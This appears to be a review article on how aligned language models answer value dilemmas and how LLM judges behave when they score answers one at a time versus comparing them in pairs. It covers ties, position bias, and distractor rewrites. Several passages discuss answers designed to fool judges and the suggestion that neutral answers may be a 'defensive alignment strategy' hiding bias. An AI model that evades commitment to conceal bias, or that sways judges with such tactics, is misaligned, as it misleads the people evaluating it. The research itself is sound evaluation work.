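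They explain the improvement in the second condition by suggesting that neutral answers filter out weak preferences. One could test this directly with the existing data by taking the forced answers, keeping only the pairs on which the same model was decisive when it could have been neutral, and checking whether the correlation rises as much. Without this check, one can't rule out that a change in wording caused part of the improvement. The forced condition reproduced Chiu and colleagues' protocol, which included questions such as which value is "more important to uphold". The new questions ask which value should take priority in a conflict, which is closer to what the dilemmas test.

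A last experiment suggests that the stated rankings are not firm priorities. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking in its system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) and told it always to favour the higher-ranked value. A few small models then made dilemma choices that matched their ranking slightly better, but many others, including all the Claude models, made choices that matched it less well. The models may have failed to follow a list of 16 priorities. They may also have linked the actions to different values from those listed in the dataset, which would limit the correlation in all three conditions.

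### A user with no preference

Nobody knows what a model's real values are, so it is hard to tell whether its neutral answers are accurate. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by telling models what to be neutral about. The models had to predict the choices of an imaginary user. In one example, the prompt described the user's attitude to risk and asked whether the user would choose a vivid tangerine or a muted pewter phone case. The prompt either left out the user's taste in colours, described a definite taste, or said the user had no consistent leaning.

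Ren and colleagues then changed only the attitude to risk. If the user has no colour preference, this should not affect the choice of phone case. They tested whether the probability of each choice stayed the same, and counted a change of more than 15 percentage points as a shift. They did not require a 50–50 split, since a user without a preference might always take the first case on the shelf.

The main test used five open-weight aligned models and 477 test cases ("worlds") about colours and sounds. The models' choices shifted in at most 3.6% of worlds when the prompt gave a definite preference, but in 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model, when the prompt stated that the user had no preference. These shifts nearly always went in the same direction as when the prompt left the preference out, so they were not random noise.

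The contrast arises partly because the same influence changes the probability of a choice much less when the model already leans strongly to one side, as with the label biases that Huang measured. A model with a definite preference can therefore pass the test even if risk influences it as much as before. But a definite preference also reduced the influence itself, measured in log-odds, to between 3% and 14% of its original size in the typical world, compared with between 37% and 87% for the statement of neutrality.

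The models had read the prompt correctly. On a separate set of 160 questions, Ren and colleagues asked five models both to report the user's preference and to choose for the user. In 515 of 800 comparisons, a model reported the user's neutrality with at least 90% accuracy but still shifted its choice. In another 262, the report was accurate and the choice was stable.

The shifts can distort measurements of other effects, such as how much a user's risk tolerance changes a model's choice. In 60 investment decisions, the models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one for a user with no colour preference. The prompt said the brochure colours were random. Changing the user from cautious to risk-seeking raised the volatile fund's share of choices by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid, but by only 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. This difference came from three of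 the five models, and the other two showed little or none.

Ren and colleagues also let the models answer "indifferent" or "not enough information". The next table shows the results for 20 questions about colour preferences, where the prompt stated that the user was indifferent. The last column shows how much of the normal effect of risk remained on questions about risk. A good simulation should stay near 100%.

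| Model | Shift, forced choice | Shift, "indifferent" allowed | Answered "indifferent" | Effect on risk questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.37 | Below 0.01 | Over 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.26 | 86% | 98% |
| Mistral 24B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 62% | 102% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.53 | 0.29 | 77% | 79% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.60 | Below 0.01 | Over 99% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 21% | 97% |

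With this remedy, Qwen2.5 was almost always neutral about colour and still responded fully to risk where risk mattered. OLMo 2 was equally neutral about colour but lost most of its response to risk. Gemma 2 rarely used the neutral answer even though the prompt called for it. Ren and colleagues summarise the remedy as either leaving the shifts high or destroying the effect of risk, which is too pessimistic about Qwen2.5.

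### Indifference or avoidance?

A neutral answer to a value dilemma may show that the model has no preference between the options, or it may be a habit from alignment training that lets the model avoid taking a side. Mahajan and colleagues lean towards the first reading, since they describe many models' preferences as weak, indeterminate or dependent on context. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) warn that frequent neutral answers may be "a defensive alignment strategy" that hides bias.

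Forcing a choice on pairs that a model called equal can help test whether it was indifferent or avoiding commitment. If it was indifferent, its choices should split evenly or depend on the order of the options. A consistent preference would suggest avoidance. By this test, GPT-4o was avoiding commitment about the 11 countries. But the persona study shows that when nothing relevant favours either option, an irrelevant association can determine a forced choice. The models chose colours systematically for users who had no colour preference, so GPT-4o's ordering of countries could also come from associations unrelated to the worth of lives. Such associations still matter if someone lets the model make the decision.

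Another test compares the choices a model makes when a neutral answer is available with those it makes when forced to pick a side. If the model answers neutrally mainly in close cases, its remaining choices should be more one-sided than its forced ones, because the close cases have been removed. If it answers neutrally regardless of its preference, the two sets should be equally one-sided. If it answers neutrally mainly to avoid giving an embarrassing answer, the remaining choices should be less one-sided.

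Marcuzzi and colleagues added the option "Prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias. In RedditBias, ten open-weight models compared stereotyped statements with their opposites. In BBQ, the same models answered questions about people in scenes that gave too little information to determine the answer. The gap in the table is the share of stereotyped choices minus the share of opposite ones, among answers that were not neutral.

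| Model | RedditBias: neutral answers | RedditBias: gap, forced and with neutral | BBQ: neutral answers | BBQ: gap, forced and with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 75, 80 | 93% | 26, 14 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 36% | 69, 82 | 95% | 34, 5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 77, 77 | 98% | 23, 11 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16% | 51, 50 | 85% | 33, 37 |

On RedditBias, the gap grew by more than five points in four of the ten models and hardly changed in the other six, which fits a mixture of the first two patterns. On BBQ, it shrank in nine of the ten, as expected if the models gave neutral answers mainly in place of stereotyped ones. However, the neutral answer is also correct on BBQ, because the scenes don't contain the information needed to choose. The same model can apparently use neutral answers differently in different tests.

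A model's explanation of its choice is not very reliable. Marcuzzi and colleagues took forced answers in which a model said it was choosing at random, and checked whether it picked the same side after they swapped the options. Random choices would match half the time. On the two tests that compare stereotypes with their opposites, including RedditBias, the choices matched in 59% to 91% of cases, depending on the model.

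A more direct test of indifference is to make one of the two options slightly better. If the model was exactly indifferent, this should break the tie. If it stays neutral as the improvements get larger, it is either avoiding the question or unable to compare the options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, created materials that would suit this test but used them only with forced choices. They took 100 events from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other events, 20 times each.

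As a version improves, a model should choose it at least as often as before. Without reasoning, this held for 41% of the comparison curves in GPT-5.4 and 54% in the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. With reasoning, it held for 59% and 74%. The criterion is strict, because a single dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, even forced choices do not always follow an improvement, so a tie that remains after one small improvement would be weak evidence of avoidance. A useful test would need several improvements of increasing size.

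A model that answers "depends" because a question is too abstract should do so less often once the question includes the details. The Llama models fit this pattern, since they mostly chose an action in the dilemmas. The Mistral variants remained neutral in nearly all of them, which looks more like avoidance, though the dilemmas may have been too evenly balanced to decide. Indifference is also implausible for any model that gives neutral answers to all 120 pairs of values. Position bias might contribute to the neutral answers, because Mahajan and colleagues swapped the order of the two values but always listed "equal" third and "depends" last.

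The persona study is the best evidence that neutral answers can be accurate. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, the models put at most 1.6% of their probability on "indifferent". When the prompt said that the user was indifferent, most of them put well over half on it, so these models were not choosing the neutral answer automatically. But the questions were about an imaginary user's taste in things like phone cases, and a model may still avoid commitment when asked about its own values or human lives.

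None of these studies compared how often base and aligned models give neutral answers to value dilemmas, so they can't show whether alignment training is responsible for those answers. Ren and colleagues examined base models, but only with prompts that left out the user's second preference. Changing the attitude to risk shifted the base models' choices in a similar way, which suggests that the association between risk-taking and bright colours comes from pre-training. A comparison on value dilemmas would have to vary the position of the neutral answers and collect forced choices on the same pairs, because a base model that picks letters at random would choose one of the two neutral answers half the time.

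## Answers scored separately and the same answers compared in pairs

A tie between two chatbot answers is easier to check than a neutral answer to a value dilemma, because human ratings, a stronger model's scores or a measured outcome can show which chatbot answer is better. If a judge gives two answers the same score, an experimenter can ask it to compare them directly and see whether it picks the better one. All the judges in this section are aligned models.

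### 7,000 pairs judged in two ways

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used questions from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people try out chatbots. Each question had five answers from Llama models, four of them similar in quality and one deliberately bad. GPT-5 scored the answers one at a time from 0 to 100. For 7,000 pairs, it also saw both answers together and replied "A", "B" or "TIE".

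| 7,000 pairs | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

The scores took only about 20 of the 101 possible values. Across all 5,000 questions, scores for the four similar answers tied in 66.5% of pairs. The tie rate for the 7,000 pairs is lower partly because 500 of them included the bad answer. If none of those 500 tied, the rate for the other 6,500 was 64%.

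In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference preferred one answer. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

The 97.9% means little by itself, because the comparison prompt told the judge not to declare a tie unless the answers were "truly indistinguishable". A judge that saw no difference could have guessed, but it would have been right only about half the time. An accuracy of 78.5% means that the judge could tell many of these answers apart. The tied scores would then come from detail lost in the output. For example, if a judge's impressions of two answers are worth 86.4 and 84.1 points but it prints only multiples of 5, both answers get an 85, while a direct comparison still favours the first.

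Landesberg does not report repeating the comparisons in the reverse order. If the order was random, position bias can only have lowered the accuracy.

A correlation computed over all answers can overstate how well separate scores distinguish between answers to the same question. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Differences between questions made up 81% of the variation in the reference, because some questions got poor answers from every model. A score can capture these differences, but that doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

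Rescaling the scores afterwards cannot restore the lost detail, because equal scores stay equal. Landesberg also tried adjusting the scores of five judges for the length of each answer. This broke ties, but on average the adjusted scores agreed less often with the reference about which answer was better.

### What the reference was

The reference was probably GPT-5's own score from 0 to 100, not a human judgment. Landesberg took it from an earlier dataset, which Landesberg and Narayan (2025) appear to describe in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. The dataset in that paper has the same number of questions from the same website, the same five sources of answers, and GPT-5's scores as its reference. If so, the 78.5% measures how well GPT-5's comparisons agree with scores that GPT-5 gave on another occasion, and people might disagree with both.

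This also makes the main result harder to interpret. If GPT-5 produced both the reference scores and the scores under test, the two sets should be similar. But the reference scores tied in only 16.1% of pairs of similar answers, compared with 66.5% for the scores under test. The correlation between the two sets was 0.47, while GPT-5.2's scores reached a correlation of 0.87 on a sample of 500 questions. Rounding to the nearest 5 could explain why small differences disappeared, but not why some answers with very different reference scores tied.

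One possible explanation is that the tied scores came from a weaker model, GPT-4.1-nano, which had scored the same answers for the 2025 paper. In another of Landesberg's tests, GPT-4.1-nano's scores correlated with GPT-5.2's at 0.49 overall and 0.29 within questions, almost the same as the 0.47 and 0.27 in the main experiment. Landesberg also reports running GPT-5 at temperature 0. Landesberg and Narayan used that setting for GPT-4.1-nano but say it was unavailable for GPT-5.

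None of this proves there was a mix-up. If there was one, the experiment shows that GPT-5 can distinguish answers that a weaker model scored equally, but it provides little evidence about what GPT-5's own scores leave out. Either way, the reference consists of separate scores with few ties, so scoring answers one at a time doesn't always lose so much detail.

### The same test with a measured outcome

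*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compares the two formats more cleanly. Two Gemini 3.5 judges read descriptions of what happened next in flights of a simulated lunar lander. They scored 2,046 descriptions from 0 to 10 and also compared pairs of them in both orders. The reference was the simulator's own reward for the rest of each flight, which does not depend on any model's opinion. The accuracies in the table count ties as half right.

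| Judge | Ties between scores | Accuracy of scores | Accuracy of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47% | 57.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 55.3% | 66.0% |

These figures imply that the scores were right in about 63% and 61% of the pairs where they differed. If they had been equally accurate on the tied pairs, most of the gap between the two formats would have disappeared for Flash-Lite and about half for Flash. The scores therefore didn't capture every difference the judges could detect, but ties were not the only weakness of the scores.

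Flash, the stronger model, was slightly better than Flash-Lite at comparing flights but slightly worse at scoring them. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, together almost half of the total. Clustering scores on a few values can therefore hide a more capable judge's advantage.

The accuracies are modest partly because the judges knew that the lander should come to rest on the pad but were not told that the simulator withholds its landing bonus if the engines are still firing slightly. When only one of two landers had crashed, the judges almost always ranked the crashed flight lower.

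### Reading the detail from the probabilities

A direct comparison is not the only way to recover a difference that the printed scores hide. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 4 with a probability of 60% and a 5 with 40%. It gives answer B a 4 with 90% and a 5 with 10%. The likeliest score is 4 for both, so the printed scores tie, but the averages differ:

A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

B: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1

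Drawing one score at random for each answer would show the same preference less efficiently. A would score higher 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9) and B 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6), with ties in the remaining 58%.

Wang and colleagues found that averages beat the most likely output in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, formats and test sets. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. The scores come from prompts without reasoning. For direct comparison, it shows whichever result was better, with or without reasoning, after averaging the probabilities from both answer orders.

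| Judge | Likeliest score | Average score | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 69.7% |

For GPT-4o and Llama, nearly all of the gain from averaging comes from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and its averages picked the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as 50%, this should add 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1.

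Direct comparison worked better than average scores only for GPT-4o, by far the most capable of the four models. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a stronger judge can use the second answer as context. For the three small models, the separate scores contained more usable information than the comparisons, but this information was visible only in the probabilities.

Averaging also helps a larger and newer model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Qwen3-235B scored 0.744 on the benchmark RewardBench 2 with average scores and 0.698 with the most likely scores. On a separate set of human preferences, averaging raised agreement only from 60.4% to 62.7%.

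Averaging helps less when the judge reasons before scoring. For GPT-4o, reasoning reduced the typical spread of the probabilities from about 10% of the scale to 4%, and the gain from averaging fell from 4.0 points to 2.3. The method also requires access to the probabilities. Without them, a developer can sample several scores and average those, as Sato and colleagues did. This can break ties, but that is useful only if the averaged scores favour the better answer. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 questions, the share of questions with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy in picking the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

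### Ties made from contradictory verdicts

A relevance study seems to contradict the low tie rate of direct comparisons. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on search results from 2019 and 2020. People had graded each text passage from 0 to 3 for its relevance to a search query. The models compared passages from different quality levels, so people had always graded one higher than the other. The paper reports tie rates from about 24% to over 45%.

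The models never declared any of these ties. The prompt required them to prefer one passage, and Yu and colleagues recorded a tie when the verdict changed after they swapped the passages. The results for the 2019 data were:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict flipped ("tie") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4% | 5.9% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.6% | 10.4% | 32.0% |
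| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 7.9% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.6% | 4.0% | 45.4% |

The lowest published rate, 23.78% for Llama on the 2020 data, is probably a misprint for 29.78%, because the three outcomes in that row add up to 94% while those in every other row add up to 100%. If so, the rates range from about 30% to 45%.

These rates can't be compared with Landesberg's 3.9%, which counts only ties the judge declared. Under that definition, the four small models had a tie rate of zero, because they had no tie option. GPT-5's rate would have been higher if a second round in reverse order had produced contradictory verdicts. The four models were also far smaller than GPT-5 and had a different task.

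Accuracy is easier to compare. Each flipped pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so with a single order Gemma would have been right in about 72% of cases on average (50.4% + 43.7%/2). The same calculation gives 72% to 77% for all four models over both years, with the misprint corrected. The models were therefore well above chance, although their verdicts often flipped.

Yu and colleagues interpret a flip as a sign that the model did not detect the difference in quality and so treated the passages as equally relevant. They count this as a form of overrating because it puts the worse passage level with the better one. The models also overrated passages when grading them separately, giving higher grades than people did in 45% to 67% of cases and lower grades in 5% to 12%.

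But position bias can also flip a verdict when the judge detects a difference. Suppose a judge picks the better passage 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge is right in both orders 45% of the time and wrong in both 5% of the time, and its verdict flips in the other 50%. These rates are close to Gemma's results. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders still shows a clear preference, with odds of 3 to 1 for the better passage.

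The models' confidence supports this explanation for many flips. In about 75% of flipped pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders. A judge that detected no difference between the answers should have given probabilities near 50%. High probabilities are also weak evidence that a verdict is correct. In 490 of Landesberg's pairs, A was better in only 61% of the cases where the judge's average probability for "A" was 98%.

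Contradictory verdicts can still contain usable information. If a judge gives A a probability of 99% when A comes first and 4% when it comes second, it picks A once and B once. The usual rule records a tie, but the average probability for A is 51.5%, a very slight preference. Wang and colleagues tested whether such slight preferences are meaningful by averaging the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes a similar method that adds up the probabilities of "A", "B" and "tie" over both orders.

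Many of the ties in the relevance study might therefore have hidden a correct preference. Yu and colleagues didn't test this, and the gain could be smaller for their models. For GPT-4o, whose judgments seldom contradicted each other, averaging first added at most about one point on RewardBench.

### When a comparison recovers the difference

A direct comparison can reveal a difference that the judge perceives but its separate scores do not show. When two flights in the lander experiment had nearly the same reward, the judges' accuracy was near chance in every format. Removing the tie option would have produced more verdicts on these pairs but no more information. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for decisive verdicts on answers with practically equal scores. Such a verdict may reveal a difference that the scores did not show, or it may change the next time someone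 runs the same prompt.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that contradictory verdicts occur mostly when the two answers are similar in quality, where even a well-calibrated judge would often produce them. The small models in the relevance study had a more serious problem, because they flipped on nearly a third of the pairs that set one of the best passages against an irrelevant one, a difference that people could see easily.

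Comparisons have less to add if the scores rarely tie. In Landesberg's sample of 500 questions, GPT-5.2's scores tied in 24.8% of pairs, while those of four other judges tied in 55% to 61%. GPT-5.2's scores were also the most useful for picking the best of four answers. Landesberg measured this usefulness as:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (best possible quality − quality of random picks)

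If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick has an average quality of 0.74. A judge that always picks the 0.90 answer has a recovery of 100%, and one that gives all four the same score has a recovery of 0%. GPT-5.2 reached 69.4%, and the other four judges reached between 18.6% and 47.7%.

With four answers, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring in two small tests:

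| Judge | Questions | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as much text as the scores. With so few questions, the differences may be partly due to chance, but the comparisons show no sign of the large advantage they had in the 7,000 pairs. GPT-5's 79.8% is also far above the scores' 21.0% recovery in the main experiment, which is another reason to doubt that GPT-5 produced those scores.

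A judge forced to choose between answers of similar quality will sometimes pick the wrong one, perhaps because of an irrelevant feature such as length, so comparisons can lose their advantage. A capable judge's separate scores may then be safer for picking one answer out of several, especially if a developer can average the possible scores for each answer, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each score.

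## Irrelevant features that sway comparisons more than scores

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features, such as length or a confident tone, sway direct comparisons more than separate scores. They call a feature a distractor if it appeals to the judge but is unrelated to the criterion in the prompt. Every judge model in this section is aligned.

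### Rewriting the losing answer

The main test used MT-Bench, with 80 questions and the answers of six early chatbots. Four judges first evaluated pairs of answers, either by scoring each answer from 1 to 7 or by comparing the two directly, with a tie allowed. For the comparisons, the researchers combined the probabilities from both answer orders. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The researchers told it to leave every fact and number unchanged, including the wrong ones. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip.

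A second test used 400 prompts that combine a question with three formatting rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules and then added a distractor to it. The judges had to judge answers only on how well they followed the rules, so the correct verdict was a tie between the original and the rewritten answer.

| Judge | Flips: scores | Flips: comparisons | Ties on equal answers: scores | Ties on equal answers: comparisons |
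|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, about 35% of preferences flipped in comparisons and 9% in scores. The three distractors had about the same effect, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

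Some of the answers treated as equal were not. One prompt asked about the weather in the Arctic and forbade the words "yes" and "no". The assertive rewrite broke this rule by calling the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart", so a tie would have been the wrong judgment.

Tripathi and colleagues also asked the two large judges to choose between an answer that followed all the rules and one that broke some of them. Making the worse answer more assertive led the judges to pick the better one much less often, especially if the worse answer broke only one or two rules. It hardly changed their accuracy when they scored the answers instead.

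Distractors can also affect leaderboards. The researchers ranked the six chatbots, then made the answers of the bottom three more assertive. These chatbots rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons and less in the one based on scores. However, the paper lists GPT-4 among the bottom three by score, although it was one of the strongest of the six. Unless this is a misprint, the ranking based on scores was harder to manipulate but was already wrong before the answers were changed.

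### One wrong answer in two tones

One MT-Bench question asks how many people boarded a bus at the terminal. Half of them got off at the first stop and 4 others got on. At the second stop, 6 got off and 8 got on, which left 25 on board. The correct answer is 38. One chatbot answered 15, and the assertive rewrite of its answer reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

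Tripathi and colleagues don't give the judges' verdicts on this example, but their explanation predicts that a judge scoring the plain answer alone would check the arithmetic, find it wrong and give it, say, a 2. The judge would give the assertive version the same score, because its tone wouldn't stand out without the plain answer next to it. When the judge sees both versions together, it can't use the arithmetic to choose between them, since both contain the same error. The most visible difference is the tone, so a judge that tends to avoid ties may choose the confident version.

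In symbols, let q be the quality of an answer as the judge perceives it, f the amount of the distractor and w its influence:

score of A = q(A) + w₁ × f(A)

preference for A over B = q(A) − q(B) + w₂ × (f(A) − f(B))

The proposed explanation is that w₂ is larger than w₁ because the contrast draws attention to the feature. But even if the two were equal, a distractor would still decide many comparisons in which q(A) and q(B) are close.

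Adding a distractor sometimes also changes an answer's length. The plain and assertive answers to the first bus question both have 12 words, but the flattering one has 43. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a newer benchmark of judge biases, limits this problem by testing features other than length only on pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias varies between model families.

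### Answers designed to fool a judge

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. For example, the second answer may be longer or more authoritative but respond to a slightly different request. The judges either scored each answer from 1 to 5 or chose between the two. The table compares their accuracy on these pairs and on 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench. In both tests, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

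| Judge | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: comparisons | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

For all four judges, comparisons were more accurate than scores on ordinary pairs but less accurate on adversarial ones. This reversal is better evidence for the mechanism than the adversarial results alone, which could mean only that the judges were bad at comparing. The effect was small in GPT-4o, the strongest judge, at six of the 319 pairs.

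The selection of the pairs may exaggerate the effect. If the benchmark's creators kept pairs because a judge had got them wrong in direct comparison, that alone would lower the accuracy of comparisons on them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy of 36.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, would fit this explanation.

Jeong and colleagues compare the problem to a job interview, in which a fluent speaker may beat a candidate with better technical skills. They also asked a judge to explain its choices, and they read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but gave the flaw too little weight and chose that answer anyway.

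### Analysing each answer alone before comparing

Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyse each answer without seeing the other, then read both answers and both analyses and pick one. In one example, the instruction was to generate an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. Answer A listed many uses of AI, and answer B described a single robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared them directly, it praised A's breadth and chose it. When it analysed A alone, it noted that the instruction called for only one example, and it then chose B.

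In a control condition, the model was asked to analyze each answer in the same way, but it could see both answers from the start. The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs.

| Judge | Plain comparison | Analyses with both visible | Separate analyses (PRePair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
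| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Average accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point when the judges analysed both answers together and by about 9 points when they analysed each one separately, so most of the benefit came from hiding the other answer during the analysis. The table leaves out Llama 3.1 8B because the paper gives the same accuracy, 61.44%, for that model in three conditions, which suggests a copying error.

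Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48%, but this is an average of relative gains. With Llama included, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 70.6%, or about 11 percentage points. PRePair needs two extra calls to the judge, although a developer can reuse an answer's analysis in later comparisons. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, it lowered accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini and made little difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. On the adversarial pairs, separate scores were slightly more accurate than PRePair for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

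### Disagreement between formats in people

People's judgments also depend on the format. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons of the same answers, all written by the small model Alpaca 7B. They then checked whether the ratings implied the same verdict as the comparison.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | People |
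|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Scores and comparisons disagreed nearly 60% of the time for both people and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this disagreement is not unique to aligned models. Most disagreements involved a tie, and relatively few were reversals. GPT-3.5 Turbo had no tie option in the comparisons, so the researchers counted a tie when its verdict changed after they swapped the answers.

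Much of the disagreement may be noise rather than an effect of the format. If the ratings and comparisons had been unrelated but had the same shares of ties and wins, they would have matched 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 33% for people, which is only slightly below the actual figures. Different people also did the rating and the comparing. Even within the comparison format, one person's verdicts matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side declared a tie.

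Length probably wasn't the cause, since winning and losing answers in the comparisons had almost the same average length. Bansal and colleagues suggest people pay attention to different qualities in each format, but they describe the difference inconsistently. In their abstract, they say people rated dense answers higher and favoured accuracy in comparisons. In the example they discuss, people preferred the denser answer in the comparison and marked it down in the ratings. Only the example fits the idea that people favour conspicuous features in comparisons.

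The researchers also asked for ratings of both answers in the same prompt. The preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. The judge gave numerical ratings in both cases, so seeing the other answer may matter more than whether the judge gives a number or a choice. But some of this disagreement could again be noise.

Reward models also looked better when people judged their picks in the format that had supplied their training data. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the picks with a reference model's answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were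 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

### Do scores resist manipulation because they tie?

Coarse scores rarely rank the wrong answer higher, partly because they often produce ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, a 70B Llama judge scored answers from 1 to 5. The answer that GPT-4 preferred got the higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the lower score in only 7.4%. The other 42.5% were ties.

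Ties can also hide the influence of a distractor. Suppose another chatbot answered the bus question with 20, which is also wrong, but showed some of its working. The judge's impression of that answer is worth 2.3 points, and its impression of the plain "15" is worth 2.1. Rewriting the "15" answer in an assertive tone adds 0.3 points in either format, which raises it to 2.4 and reverses the direct comparison. But both printed scores are 2 before and after the rewrite, so the scores appear unaffected by the distractor even though it influenced the judge equally in both formats.

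Whole-number scores make it harder to change the winner even when the answers aren't tied. An answer that trails by one point must gain two points to win, but in a comparison it only has to seem slightly better.

Tripathi and colleagues don't say how they counted pairs whose scores tied before the rewrite, which had no losing answer to rewrite. They say they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, which would normally prevent ties. But their judges gave identical scores to 85–93% of the equal answers, so at least in that test they must have rounded the averages or used the most likely score.

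By a rough calculation, a tie rate of 74% would be enough to reduce a flip rate of 35% to 9%, if tied pairs can't flip and all other pairs are equally easy to sway. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings, also from 1 to 7, tied on 57% of pairs. That tie rate would reduce the flip rate from 35% to 15%, most of the way to 9%. Close pairs are probably the most likely to tie and the easiest to sway, so the reduction could be even larger.

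The experiment also lacks a control in which o3-mini rewrites the losing answer without adding a distractor. Because only losing answers changed, random disturbances could flip verdicts in their favour but not against them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict when it repeated a comparison 50 times. Tripathi and colleagues avoided most of this randomness by reading the probabilities, but a neutral rewording might still flip a close verdict.

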